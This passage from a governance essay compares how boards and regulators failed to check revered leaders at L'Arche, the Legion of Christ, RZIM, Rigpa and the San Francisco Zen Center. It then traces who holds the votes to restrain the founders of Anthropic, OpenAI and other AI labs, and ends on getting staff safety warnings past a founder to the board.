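At L'Arche the teaching was secret, and Vanier had been a disciple before he was a leader. In 1950 he joined Eau Vive, a Catholic study centre near Paris run by Thomas Philippe, a Dominican friar who had devised a theology to justify sexual acts with nuns and young women. The commission identified two stages in how Philippe gained influence over Vanier. For about a year and a half Vanier admired him, travelled to Rome with him and took him as spiritual director. The sexual initiation followed in 1952, through a woman whom Philippe had already initiated. Philippe then wrote to tell Vanier that she and another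 woman should advise him and that he should "not seek light elsewhere". Someone who heard this doctrine without already trusting Philippe might well have left, but Vanier heard it through a man he remembered, more than fifty years later, as "a presence of God".

Members of the Legion of Christ took a private vow never to criticise a superior and to report anyone who did. A member who complained about Maciel therefore broke the vow, and so did a colleague who listened and told nobody.

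RZIM was an American nonprofit with a board and a finance department. It had no such vow or doctrine, but trust in Zacharias's character had much the same effect there as obedience had elsewhere. Guidepost found that leaders' "veneration (bordering on devotion)" for him and his family discouraged honest discussion and put loyalty above almost everything else, according to Christianity Today's *RZIM Spent Nearly $1M Suing Ravi Zacharias Abuse Victim* (2022). RZIM is the most useful of the five cases for someone judging a company. Its directors believed only that Zacharias was a good man, so a reader can't dismiss their failure as the product of an exotic belief, as they might with Rigpa's.

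### What people knew, and whom they told

In late 1994 a woman known as Janice Doe sued Sogyal and Rigpa in the United States, alleging physical, sexual and mental abuse. Gaffney was heavily involved in the response. The Charity Commission discussed the allegations with all four British trustees on 9 November. In a circular nine days later, the charity warned that the media might exploit the complaint and said that Rigpa could not respond to the allegations. Susan Burrows, who later became a trustee, was one of the signatories. In May 2007 a former trustee met her to discuss another student's allegation, and she regarded the relationship as one between consenting adults. In 2019 the Commission asked her whether anyone had told her of abuse before the students' letter of 2017, and she replied "absolutely not".

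The people in charge were Sogyal's students and interpreted these complaints as students would, so nobody had to hide the complaints from them. The Commission, as regulator, didn't correct for this, because it relied on Sogyal's followers to tell it whether he was dangerous. It has since destroyed its internal records from 1994, but it thinks it probably accepted the assurances of most of the trustees and took no further action. It found no sign that anyone had reported a further concern to it before 2017.

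RZIM is different because Guidepost found no evidence that anyone inside knew Zacharias was abusing massage therapists. Some colleagues knew that he had invested in spas around Atlanta, some that he travelled alone with a female massage therapist, and some that he had used a ministry scholarship fund to give large sums to at least three therapists. He had an injured back, and each fact had an innocent explanation when considered on its own.

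Leaders had also heard allegations about Zacharias's behaviour since at least 2008, when someone reportedly saw him holding hands with a young woman in Singapore. In 2011 a director flew there at Zacharias's request to discuss his visit to a massage studio. Zacharias said he had needed treatment for his back, then added that he had never looked at pornography, a remark the director thought odd. Superiors sidelined staff who asked questions, which people in the office called being "sent to Siberia".

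The history of L'Arche shows that telling people the truth about a revered man can also fail. In March 1951 a Carmelite friar exposed Philippe's conduct at a convent near Paris. Church superiors removed the prioress and banned Philippe from that convent, but did not inform the Vatican. Two women from Eau Vive complained to the Dominicans in May. The Holy Office, the Vatican department responsible for doctrine, opened an investigation eleven months later but did little until late 1955. In May 1956 it found Philippe guilty of serious sexual abuse of adult women and of procuring an abortion. It barred him from all ministry and closed Eau Vive.

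While the case was open, the Dominicans told several influential people about the charges, hoping to silence Philippe's defenders. Vanier's parents and Eau Vive's management board concluded that the charges were slander. Vanier wrote to Philippe and met him in secret throughout the ban. In 1964 Philippe moved to Trosly-Breuil, the village where Vanier was founding L'Arche, and the women who had remained loyal to him followed. Because the Vatican kept its file closed, volunteers who joined L'Arche over the next half-century could not find out that the Holy Office had described Vanier as Philippe's "most fanatical disciple" in a report to the pope.

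### How RZIM's directors avoided finding out

RZIM's directors had the legal authority to stop Zacharias. In April 2017 a lawyer for Lori Anne Thompson, a Canadian supporter, and her husband wrote to him. Thompson accused Zacharias of exchanging sexual messages with her and soliciting nude photographs, and the lawyer threatened to sue unless the couple received $5 million. Such demands are common before a lawsuit, but this one gave directors who already trusted Zacharias a reason to see him as the victim. More than three years later, RZIM (2020) still opened its public account of the allegations with the lawyer's threat and the sum demanded.

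According to Guidepost, the executive committee, a small group of directors, decided within days that RZIM would pay all of Zacharias's legal costs. It did not investigate the accusation or tell the full board about this decision. One committee member introduced Zacharias to a law firm and arranged for a donor to make gifts that the ministry could redirect to the fees. Zacharias sued the Thompsons that August. The law firm sent its bills to a single director, who contacted the chief financial officer, and finance staff paid the bills without reading them. The paperwork went into a confidential file that was exempt from the usual approvals.

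The lawyers also assembled a binder of the emails between Zacharias and Thompson. The executive committee agreed that only one member would have access to it, and he told Guidepost that he did not open it until after the case settled. Zacharias paid the Thompsons $250,000. He then told the board that a non-disclosure agreement prevented him from giving details, and the minutes record no questions about it.

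RZIM lent Zacharias $260,000 to cover the settlement and associated costs, despite its policy against personal loans. In spring 2018 the committee gave him a $400,000 bonus, enough to repay the loan and pay the tax on the bonus. Including legal fees of more than $560,000, the ministry spent about $960,000 on the case, while Zacharias stated publicly that it had spent nothing.

RZIM's leaders and staff have given two explanations for this failure. Malhotra (2021), in *Letter to RZIM Board Chairman*, argued that Zacharias and his senior staff had withheld key information from the board. When Malhotra, the ministry's spokeswoman, raised questions in 2017, a senior leader asked her "Whose side are you on?", according to Christianity Today (2021). The board's open letter, RZIM (2021), also describes Zacharias's explanations as deceptive, but it admits that misplaced trust led the directors to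 oversee him too little. The difference affects the remedy. A board that lacks information needs to hear directly from staff, but that would not have helped the executive committee members, who could have opened the binder at any time during the lawsuit. The board accepts that it failed but disputes parts of Guidepost's report and maintains that the payments were legal.

According to The New York Review of Books, Baker bypassed the Zen Center's legal board of directors by using an "Abbot's Council" of senior priests he had picked himself. In 1979 he persuaded this council to give him $25,000 for a BMW. But the legal board kept its powers, and because it had not approved his decisions, it had less to defend when it turned against him.

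### Dependence and the good cause

The people these leaders harmed often had the most to lose by complaining. Maciel's victims were boys who had left their families to live in his seminaries. One massage therapist told Miller & Martin that Zacharias arranged for his ministry to support her financially and then required sex from her. She said he warned her that if she spoke out and ruined his reputation, she would be responsible for millions of souls losing their salvation.

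Insiders who had not been harmed themselves reasoned in a similar but milder way. When RZIM issued a false statement about its money, an accountant wrote to the chief financial officer that there were no immediate consequences and added, "I just pray the ministry is never challenged or brought to account." The chief executive received the email the same day, but nobody corrected the statement for years. The accountant could see that exposure would damage an organisation he or she believed in, but could not see the harm to the Thompsons.

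Most followers had a different experience of the leader from his victims. The Lewis Silkin investigator found that many people felt they had benefited greatly from Sogyal's teaching, and that life in his inner circle was very different from what other students saw. A survey of Rigpa's members would have recorded much sincere gratitude. Victims may not call their experience abuse either, and a complaints office that waits for a formal allegation would miss those who don't. Sojourners' *Jean Vanier Began L’Arche to Cover Abusive ‘Mystical-Sexual’ Practices, Finds Report* says that some of the 25 women at L'Arche did not use the word, though all placed what happened somewhere between control and abuse.

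### How Baker and Maciel lost power

Tricycle's *Shoes Outside the Door*, a review of Downing's history of the same name, reports that someone noticed a female student's shoes outside Baker's cabin at Tassajara, the Zen Center's mountain monastery. In spring 1983 the Center's leaders confronted him about the affair, and he went on leave. He resigned on 20 December. Wind Bell's *Zen Center News* (1984) printed the letter in which he wrote that as abbot he was now "more damaging to the Sangha", the community of practitioners, than helpful.

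Several things made Baker easier to remove than the others. His students could see the car and the shoes. His critics included senior priests, whose support he needed to run the Center. He had also inherited his position from his teacher, Shunryu Suzuki, who appointed him shortly before dying in 1971. Members had revered Suzuki, so they could reject Baker and remain loyal to his teacher. Followers of a founder have no earlier teacher to stay loyal to. At an AI lab, the written mission might serve the same purpose if staff believe in it independently of the person who wrote it. Even after the break, Baker told members in letters that he was still the Center's chief priest.

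The Vatican took half a century to stop Maciel. It suspended him in 1956 while it investigated reports that he was addicted to painkillers. Several boys in his care later said they had lied to protect him, and he was back in charge by 1959. Juan Vaca, who had led the Legion in the United States, sent accusations of sexual abuse to Rome through his bishop in 1976 and 1978 and wrote to Pope John Paul II in 1989, but nothing came of it. In 1997 nine former members described the abuse to the Hartford Courant, an American newspaper, and the next year a group of them filed a formal complaint with the Vatican, where it stalled. John Paul II admired Maciel and publicly congratulated him as late as November 2004.

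Within weeks of that tribute Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, who ran the successor to the Holy Office, reopened the case. He sent a church prosecutor, Charles Scicluna, to hear the accusers in New York and Mexico. In May 2006, with Ratzinger now pope, the Vatican told Maciel to give up public ministry for a life of prayer and penance. It decided against a trial, citing his age, 86, and his health. The Legion responded that he was innocent and had chosen, like Christ, not to defend himself. It began to disown him only in 2009, the year after his death, when it acknowledged that he had fathered a daughter.

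Popes had the power to remove Maciel throughout. The investigators of the 1950s questioned boys who lived under his control, while Scicluna questioned men who had left decades earlier and no longer needed anything from him. In 1994 the Charity Commission made a similar mistake to the 1950s investigators when it relied on Rigpa's trustees. A letter that eight current and former students signed in July 2017 finally ended Sogyal's leadership. It reached the internet within days, and he retired in August. Rigpa did not suspend him even after the letter. In its first statement, which Sperry printed in *Sogyal Rinpoche to enter “period of retreat and reflection”*, Rigpa said it respected his decision to step back and found it wise.

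### The rules that came afterwards

The Zen Center made the most fundamental change. It gave up having a single heir and in 1988 adopted a policy of several abbots at once, each for a limited term, according to *Notes on the Corporate History of the San Francisco Zen Center*. Terms later settled at four years with an option of three more. The limits were fairly loose at first, since one of the abbots who took office in 1988 stayed until 1997. But Lion's Roar describes a wider decentralisation of both teaching and administration. Morgan, writing as chair of the board, told members that the directors would vote at their October meeting on whether to replace the co-abbots with a central abbot and two local ones, and she invited comments on the draft bylaw. This is routinization in Weber's sense, because the board can now redesign a position that one teacher used to confer on another.

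Rigpa adopted a code of conduct in June 2018 and set up a Grievance Council of senior western Buddhist teachers to hear complaints from members and the public (Rigpa, 2018). Its three main international leaders resigned from governance after the Lewis Silkin report, according to Rigpa Fellowship's *Safeguarding & Governance Report*. The Charity Commission still considered progress too slow and opened a formal inquiry that November. It disqualified Gaffney as a charity trustee for eight years and removed Burrows, one of the four people who had commissioned the Lewis Silkin report. Burrows may never again serve as a trustee or senior manager of a charity in England and Wales. A new board then cut the British charity's governance ties to the international body.

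L'Arche accepted institutional responsibility for failing to spot the abuse. L'Arche International's *Publication of the Study Commission's report* also offers a listening service, outside the organisation's operational structures, for anyone with information about Vanier, Philippe or similar situations. The pope abolished the Legion's vow against criticism, and a papal delegate oversaw the rewriting of its constitutions. RZIM changed the least of the three. Guidepost advised it to publish its directors' names and to recruit some directors with no close ties to the family of Ravi Zacharias, whose eldest daughter had been chief executive. The board received this advice in mid-2021. It released the advice, with a covering letter that no director signed, the following February, shortly before Christianity Today published its story.

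It is hard to tell whether any of these rules work. The Zen Center's rules have lasted longest, and the Center has had no comparable crisis since. But it has also never again had a leader with both Baker's ambition and his sole authority. The rules may have prevented another such leader, or the members may have stopped wanting one.

### Testing the pattern

These cases suggest a sequence in which a group treats obedience or trust as a virtue, complaints reach people who share that trust, victims depend on the group too much to risk leaving, and bystanders stay quiet to protect the group's good work. Research on organisations supports parts of this sequence but suggests that it varies more than these cases indicate.

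In *Comprehending the Incomprehensible* (2018), Donald Palmer and Valerie Feldman use organisation theory to explain child sexual abuse in institutions, drawing on material from Australia's Royal Commission on the subject. They consider separately how an organisation makes abuse possible, whether anyone detects it, and how people respond when they do. The five organisations failed at different points. Rigpa's leaders and the Vatican received complaints and didn't respond. RZIM's directors didn't detect the abuse because they declined to look at evidence available to them. Most people at L'Arche saw no signs of abuse because a small group kept its practices secret for decades. A telephone hotline might have helped at L'Arche, but at Rigpa in 2007 it would have sent another complaint to people who were already ignoring several. Palmer and Feldman write about children, so their analysis is less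 useful for cases involving adults, whose apparent consent gave Burrows a reason to do nothing.

In *Crises of Charismatic Legitimacy and Violent Behavior in New Religious Movements* (2002), the sociologist Lorne Dawson argues that charismatic leaders have to maintain an impressive persona, keep followers from identifying with them too strongly, accept routinization and keep producing successes. Leaders who manage these tasks badly may demand more proof of loyalty and isolate the group, which in rare cases leads to violence. Baker fits this account quite well. He expanded the Zen Center rapidly and avoided routinization by inventing a council that would agree with him.

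By Dawson's tests, Vanier managed his charisma admirably. He lived modestly, L'Arche spread around the world, and he handed over the running of its first community in the early 1980s. Yet the commission's count of women extends to 2019, because people continued to seek him out for spiritual guidance long after he gave up his offices. Term limits and succession plans can restrain what a leader does through an office, but Vanier's power over these women didn't come from an office.

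All five cases became public, which biases the sample. Suppose that 40 revered leaders misuse their position, that boards quietly stop 30 of them within a year, and that five of the remaining ten end in scandal. A study of the scandals would find five boards that failed and none that succeeded, even though 30 of the 40 did their job. Plenty of monasteries also teach obedience without abuse like Sogyal's, but nobody commissions long studies of them. The five cases can therefore show how checks fail, but not how often they fail or how dangerous obedience is by itself.

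### How far this applies to companies

A board can fail in much the same way without a revered founder. Hill and Shapira (2025) trace Wells Fargo's fraudulent accounts, Volkswagen's emissions cheating and Boeing's 737 Max crashes to flawed corporate culture, in companies that had well-funded compliance programmes and well-constituted boards. In the final version of their article, Hill and Shapira (2026) urge directors to rethink how they structure their boards. These examples make the religious cases look less unusual and make it harder to blame charisma alone, since directors evidently also neglect bad news about people they don't revere.

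Employees of an AI lab are much freer than Sogyal's inner circle or Maciel's seminarians. They live in their own homes, and a good engineer can find another job within weeks. This freedom protects employees who leave, but it does little for people outside the company if the doubters are the ones who go. Large shareholdings can also keep employees quiet, which stipends at a Zen monastery could not do.

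The harms differ more. Sexual abuse happens in private, and once the facts are clear almost everyone agrees that it is wrong. A founder who releases a model too early does so in front of hundreds of colleagues, and honest directors can read the same test results and disagree about whether the risk was acceptable. Opening the binder at RZIM might have settled the matter quickly, but directors at a lab would often argue about the raw results, and the founder might win because he or she knows the technology better than most of them. Directors therefore need both access to the results and someone independent who can explain them.

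The lessons about handling information apply best to AI labs because they depend least on religion. At a lab, the nearest equivalent of the binder is the full record of safety tests on a model the founder wants to release, including the testers' objections. A new director can ask whether all board members are allowed to read that record and which of them have read it.

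## Working out who holds the votes at each lab

RZIM's directors could have dismissed Zacharias at any time. Directors at an AI lab may have less power, because the founder may be able to replace them first. Judging whether a board could restrain a founder requires knowing who chose the directors and who can remove them.

Most of the answer is in two documents. A company files its charter with the state where it incorporates, and it publishes a prospectus before it sells shares to the public. Both are long, but a reader can find what matters in four steps.

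1. List every seat on the board, including the empty ones.
2. Find out who fills each seat. Different groups of shareholders often elect different directors.
3. Find out who can remove the directors, then who can remove the people with that power, and so on up the chain.
4. Find out who can change the rules, and how many votes that takes.

The last step can undo the others, because a founder who can't remove a director may still have the votes to rewrite the charter and abolish the director's seat.

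### Anthropic's seven seats

*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives the clearest account of Anthropic's board before its listing. Loops worked through the charter in early October, when the board had seven seats. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees had no financial stake in the company, had the right to fill the other four seats. It had appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Loops inferred by elimination that it had also appointed Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

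This explains why some accounts give the trust three directors and others four. In October it had the right to fill four seats and had filled three. The listing did not reduce that right. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of the prospectus from two days before trading began, gives the trust a majority of the "authorized" board, so empty seats count too. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives the trust four of seven seats on the day of the listing.

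When every seat is filled, the trust's directors can outvote the other three by four to three. If one of their seats is vacant, the board can split three to three, and under the charter that loops read, the chief executive then breaks the tie unless he has a conflict of interest. Amodei would presumably have one in a vote on his own dismissal, so the tie-break probably wouldn't protect his job, but his side could win on other matters, such as whether to release a model. Anthropic had to amend its charter again to create new shares for the listing, so a director should check whether the tie-break is still there. Even if it isn't, the trust's directors have no majority until the trustees fill the vacant seat.

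The trust's power comes from a single Class T share, which pays no dividends and carries no vote on general shareholder business. It lets the trust elect and remove its own directors, and Lichtenberg reports that it has no expiry date. The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei themselves, so they would have to choose four directors willing to do it.

The trustees' other powers are small. The prospectus says they have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They are entitled to advance notice of certain actions, such as, according to loops, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. A trustee who objected could then ask the trust's directors to vote against the action.

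The third step is to find out who can remove the trustees. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so only the other trustees can remove them, unless the unpublished trust agreement provides otherwise. Four of the five places were full in late October. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was chair. The others were Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. After a close reading of the prospectus, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the trust still looked like a good body for governance but not for AI safety (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Directors with good general judgement can still ask hard questions about a release, but they will need someone else to tell them what those questions are.

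The founders also influence appointments in ways that the seat count does not show. They helped to select the first trustees. Daniela Amodei chairs the board and sits on the committee that nominates directors, according to a Reuters report and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts "controlled companies". Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls its board, and this exemption allows the chief executive's sister to sit on the committee. The board's safety and risk committee is more independent of the founders, since its members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell.

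### The founders' single share

On 20 November Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering had closed, with buyers taking 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, about $94 billion in all. The company had five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote a share on general matters, never more than 49.9 per cent in total |
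| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | The power to elect and remove a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | A financial stake, but no vote unless the law requires one |

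General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. On these matters, the founders' company, Founder LLC, has 50.1% of the votes and Class A holders have 49.9%, no matter how many Class A shares Anthropic issues. The founders would win even if every Class A holder voted against them.

Popular AI points out that the percentages for Class F and Class T can't be added together because they apply to different votes. The founders can't use their 50.1 per cent to elect any of the trust's directors, and the trust has no say in electing the other three.

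The seven members of Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, who is often called a co-founder and has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, is not a member. The majority decides, so any four members control the vote, as Wise (2026) observes in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Dario Amodei therefore needs three other members to win a shareholder vote, and his sister Daniela could be one of them. This is a real limit, and Mark Zuckerberg has no equivalent at Meta. But the founders left OpenAI together, and outsiders cannot know how often they disagree.

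If the founders can't reach a majority, their votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so the other shareholders in effect decide. For example, if Class A holders vote 60 to 40 for a proposal, the founders' votes also count 60 to 40 for it, and it passes. A deadlock is unlikely while the group has seven members, because one side of a yes-or-no vote will have at least four unless somebody abstains. If one founder left, the remaining six could split three against three.

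The share expires once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Five founders would have to leave for that to happen, and control would narrow as they left, because with three members remaining, any two could cast 50.1 per cent of the votes. After the share expires, Class A holders will decide the elections that the founders decide now. The board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so Class A holders will not be able to replace it all in one election.

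None of this depends on how much of the company the founders own. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Amodei's stake at about 2 per cent, and Lichtenberg notes that a co-founder could give away 98 per cent of their shares and keep a say over the controlling vote. This makes it easier for the founders to honour their pledge to donate most of their equity, but as they donate it, they will stand to lose less money from a bad decision while keeping the same votes.

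In September Anthropic asked existing shareholders to approve this arrangement, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Among other things, they gave up their own board seat. Before the listing, preferred investors elected one director, who could have joined the trust's four to form a majority of five against the Amodeis. The founders now decide that seat as well as the siblings' two. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei as chief executive, he could therefore stay on the board, because the founders, not the trust, elect him to it.

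Investors also have forms of power other than votes. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12 per cent, but that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Google's Class N shares give it no vote on whether Anthropic should delay a product, but a delay that cost enough revenue could put some of that $30 billion at risk. A director tracing the votes should therefore read the financing contracts too.

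### Who could abolish the trust

Before the listing, the best available figure for overruling the trust was 85 per cent of stockholders' votes. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an automated comparison of claims about the trust with an earlier charter, reports that the threshold rose to 85 per cent after November 2024 and that an alternative route involved 75 per cent of the founders' own voting stock. A second check on the same site found that non-voting preferred shares and the trust's share did not count towards the earlier threshold, and it dated the change to a year later. Both notes are machine-written and they give different dates, so they are weak evidence of who controls the company.

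If the 85 per cent rule still applied, and applied to all general votes, outside shareholders could never reach it alone, because Class A shares carry only 49.9 per cent of the votes. The founders would start with 50.1 per cent and need another 34.9 points, which is 70 per cent of the Class A votes. Each of the seven already has about 240 million Class A shares, and together these make up roughly a tenth of the company's 17 billion or so shares of all kinds. The founders would therefore need at most two-thirds of the Class A votes that other people hold. According to Rijo, Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, so they would need slightly fewer votes from others.

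There is good reason to doubt that the rule survived. In the charter that Anthropic adopted in September, loops found no provision that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and large majorities of several share classes. The writer supposed that the real mechanism for dissolving the trust was in the trust agreement, which was not public. In late October the Wall Street Journal also described the trust's terms as undisclosed, in an article that Bilanz published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

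Mowshowitz instead reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees support them. This would give a purpose to the Class E shares, which employees hold and which, according to Popular AI, carry votes on specified protections. The 85 per cent calculation would no longer apply, because the founders would need the votes of employees, whom Anthropic hired partly for their belief in its mission, rather than those of the public.

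Employees might well use that power to defend the trust, if they see it as part of the mission. But OpenAI's employees sided with Altman against the directors who dismissed him in 2023, and a vote to weaken the trust would probably come in a similar crisis, with the founders on one side and four trustees whom few staff have met on the other. Anyone who intends to rely on the trust should check the current charter for the voting threshold, the classes of stock that count towards it and whether the trustees have a veto. Whether the trust can be relied on could depend on whether weakening it requires the votes of two-thirds of outside investors or those of the staff.

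### OpenAI

OpenAI's chain of control is shorter. In October 2025 it turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation owns 26 per cent of the company, too little to win an ordinary shareholder vote, but it has a separate right to appoint and remove every director, which OpenAI confirmed in a memorandum with California's attorney general. If the directors refused to dismiss Altman, the Foundation could replace them with people who would.

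Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, so this arrangement may be no stronger than Anthropic's, in which the founders keep three seats. Suppose each board had eight members and seven people sat on both. The Foundation would never remove the chief executive while those seven supported him, and if they turned against him, they could dismiss him through the commercial board without the Foundation. The nonprofit adds a check only to the extent that its directors are different people from the commercial board's directors, or that the same people vote differently when they meet as a charity.

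They may find that hard. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She considers the arrangement better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But she says outsiders can't judge how well OpenAI governs itself, because it is required to publish so little.

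OpenAI has taken some steps to separate the boards. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, does not sit on the commercial board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the commercial board as an observer without a vote. This is useful because he can report what he hears to the Foundation's board, which has the power to replace the commercial directors. A director applying the procedure to OpenAI should count the Foundation directors who, like these two, have no vote on the commercial board, because they keep the Foundation's board from being the same group as the commercial one.

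Dismissing a chief executive is also a clumsy way to stop one decision. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its procedure for handling dangerous capabilities, an internal group assesses a model and recommends safeguards, but Altman or someone designated in his place decides whether it is safe enough to release. Kolter's committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's thresholds. It is less clear who would make the final decision at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that such decisions go to the board.

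### The other labs

At Meta, Zuckerberg has about 60 per cent of the votes, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*, a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle. Meta's directors could vote to dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then elect new directors to reappoint him, even if every other shareholder voted against them. The directors know this when they decide whether to challenge him. No trust or foundation is entitled to seats on Meta's board.

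Elon Musk's SpaceX, which took over his AI lab xAI in 2026, also has two classes of shares, and according to the same report he has "significant voting power". His position is as secure as Zuckerberg's only if he has more than half of the votes that elect directors. If he has 45 per cent, for example, enough of the other shareholders voting together could still defeat him. An xAI employee who wants to know who could overrule Musk would need to look at SpaceX's charter, because the lab's own board, if it has one, answers to SpaceX.

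Google DeepMind is also part of a larger company, but its founder does not run that company. The management of Alphabet, Google's parent, can replace the lab's chief executive without a shareholder vote, which makes the head of Google DeepMind the easiest of these leaders to remove. But those managers have a commercial business to run, and nobody outside Alphabet has the job of protecting the lab's original mission. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a narrow majority of its votes.

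After leaving OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever helped to found Safe Superintelligence and Mira Murati helped to found Thinking Machines. Both companies are private and don't have to publish a prospectus. Their charters only partly show who holds the votes. A charter can give one director more than one vote, but investors in private companies also often sign voting agreements that oblige them to support certain directors. A prospective investor can insist on seeing these documents before investing. A job applicant has less leverage but can at least ask who elects the board and whether the founder can remove directors.

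| Lab | Who could dismiss the chief executive? | Who could stop them? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A majority of the board, with four of seven seats chosen by the trust | Directors elected by the founders, if the trust leaves a seat empty; founders and employees, if they can overrule the trust |
| OpenAI | The commercial board, or the Foundation by replacing that board | Directors who sit on both boards and support Altman |
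| Meta | The board, on paper | Zuckerberg, by electing new directors |
| SpaceX, including xAI | The board, on paper | Musk, if he has most of the votes |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management | Alphabet's board, and behind it Page and Brin |
| Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines | Usually the board, subject to the charter | Whoever the charter and voting agreements favour |

The table covers formal power only. The employees and investors who got Altman his job back in 2023 had no vote on the matter.

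### Who checks the mission guardians

Anthropic and OpenAI have both given a decisive role to a mission guardian, a person or body outside ordinary shareholder control that can put a company's mission ahead of profit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the trust, explains the reasoning. Anthropic's founders believed that AI might soon become immensely powerful, and they wanted experts in AI and ethics to eventually elect a majority of the board. But if nobody can remove the guardians, they hold unchecked power instead of the founder.

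In a paper that Fortune (2026) describes, Fried and Reiter argue that such guardians can harm investors and bring about the opposite of what they intended. They call this danger the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Fried does not think OpenAI's restructuring has solved the problem.

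The best-known dispute at Ben & Jerry's illustrates both kinds of harm. In 2021 the company announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories. Several American states withdrew pension money from Unilever in response. The next year Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, who kept selling in the territories. Unilever's shareholders had borne the cost of the protest, and the independent directors had lost control of the sales they wanted to end.

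An AI lab could repeat this on a larger scale. If the trust's directors made Anthropic withhold a model for a year, its customers might move to a lab with weaker safeguards, and its researchers might follow. The trustees would neither lose money nor answer to voters. They might also do harm by doing nothing, which would be harder to see. A trust that always re-elected the directors the founders liked would reassure the public that somebody was watching, which might lead people to demand fewer other protections.

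The argument has a weak point when applied to AI, because investors' losses don't show that the guardians made a mistake. Protecting the mission will sometimes cost investors a great deal of money. A lab's accounts would look much the same whether it withdrew a dangerous model or withdrew a safe one out of panic. Fried and Reiter's worry is more convincing where the guardians fail by their own standard, as they did over the West Bank, than where shareholders have only done worse than they hoped.

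The opposite worry is that guardians whom other people can remove will protect very little. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on AI Lab Watch, points out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. It argues that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The post was written before the listing, when the obvious threat was investors who wanted higher profits. Now that the founders have most of the general votes, the same objection applies to them. If they can abolish the trust with their employees' help, it can restrain them only when they would rather give way than try to abolish it.

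Even a trust that can be abolished can be of some use. Founders who wanted to abolish it would have to collect votes and give a reason, and while they did, employees could object and officials could ask what the trustees had done to provoke it. A safety dispute that the founders might have settled privately in a day would become public and take weeks. That would help if the danger is a rushed release, but not much if the founders give a persuasive reason and the staff are inclined to believe it.

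Both arguments are sound, and they conflict only if the people who can remove the guardians are the people the guardians are supposed to restrain. A company could let a court remove a trustee for corruption or neglect, but not for an unpopular decision. It could also ask outside institutions to nominate some trustees, or require trustees to publish their reasons for appointing or removing a director. In Bovens's terms, each measure would give the guardians a forum to answer to other than the founder. Nobody has tried such a combination at a large AI lab, and outside nominators could have loyalties of their own.

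Anthropic's one-year terms make trustees answerable, but only to one another. A trustee who thinks the others have become too close to Amodei needs their votes to stay on. Longer, non-renewable terms would remove that pressure but would also keep a poor trustee in place for longer. Frazier called the choice of five people for such consequential decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

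Anyone Anthropic's trustees invite to join them should ask to read two documents before accepting. The first is the trust agreement, which ought to show who can dissolve the trust. The second is a separate voting agreement, to which the charter implies the trust is a party. Neither was public in October, and loops raised the possibility that the voting agreement obliges the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. If it does, the trustees have less choice over their four seats than the prospectus suggests.

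## Getting warnings from staff past the founder

The directors and trustees who could remove a founder need a reason to do it, but most of what they learn about the lab comes from the founder or people who report to the founder.

Even an honest founder is a poor sole source of warnings for the board. Suppose one model release in ten has a serious safety problem, and the founder tells the board about half of these problems but overlooks or plays down the rest. When the founder reports no problem, the chance that there is one falls from 10 per cent to about 5. If a safety team independently catches half of the problems and also reports none, the chance falls to just under 3 per cent. The team's report adds nothing if the founder edits it. And if the problem is the founder's own conduct, such as pressing testers to soften a result, the founder will hardly ever mention it, so the directors learn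 almost nothing from the founder's silence.

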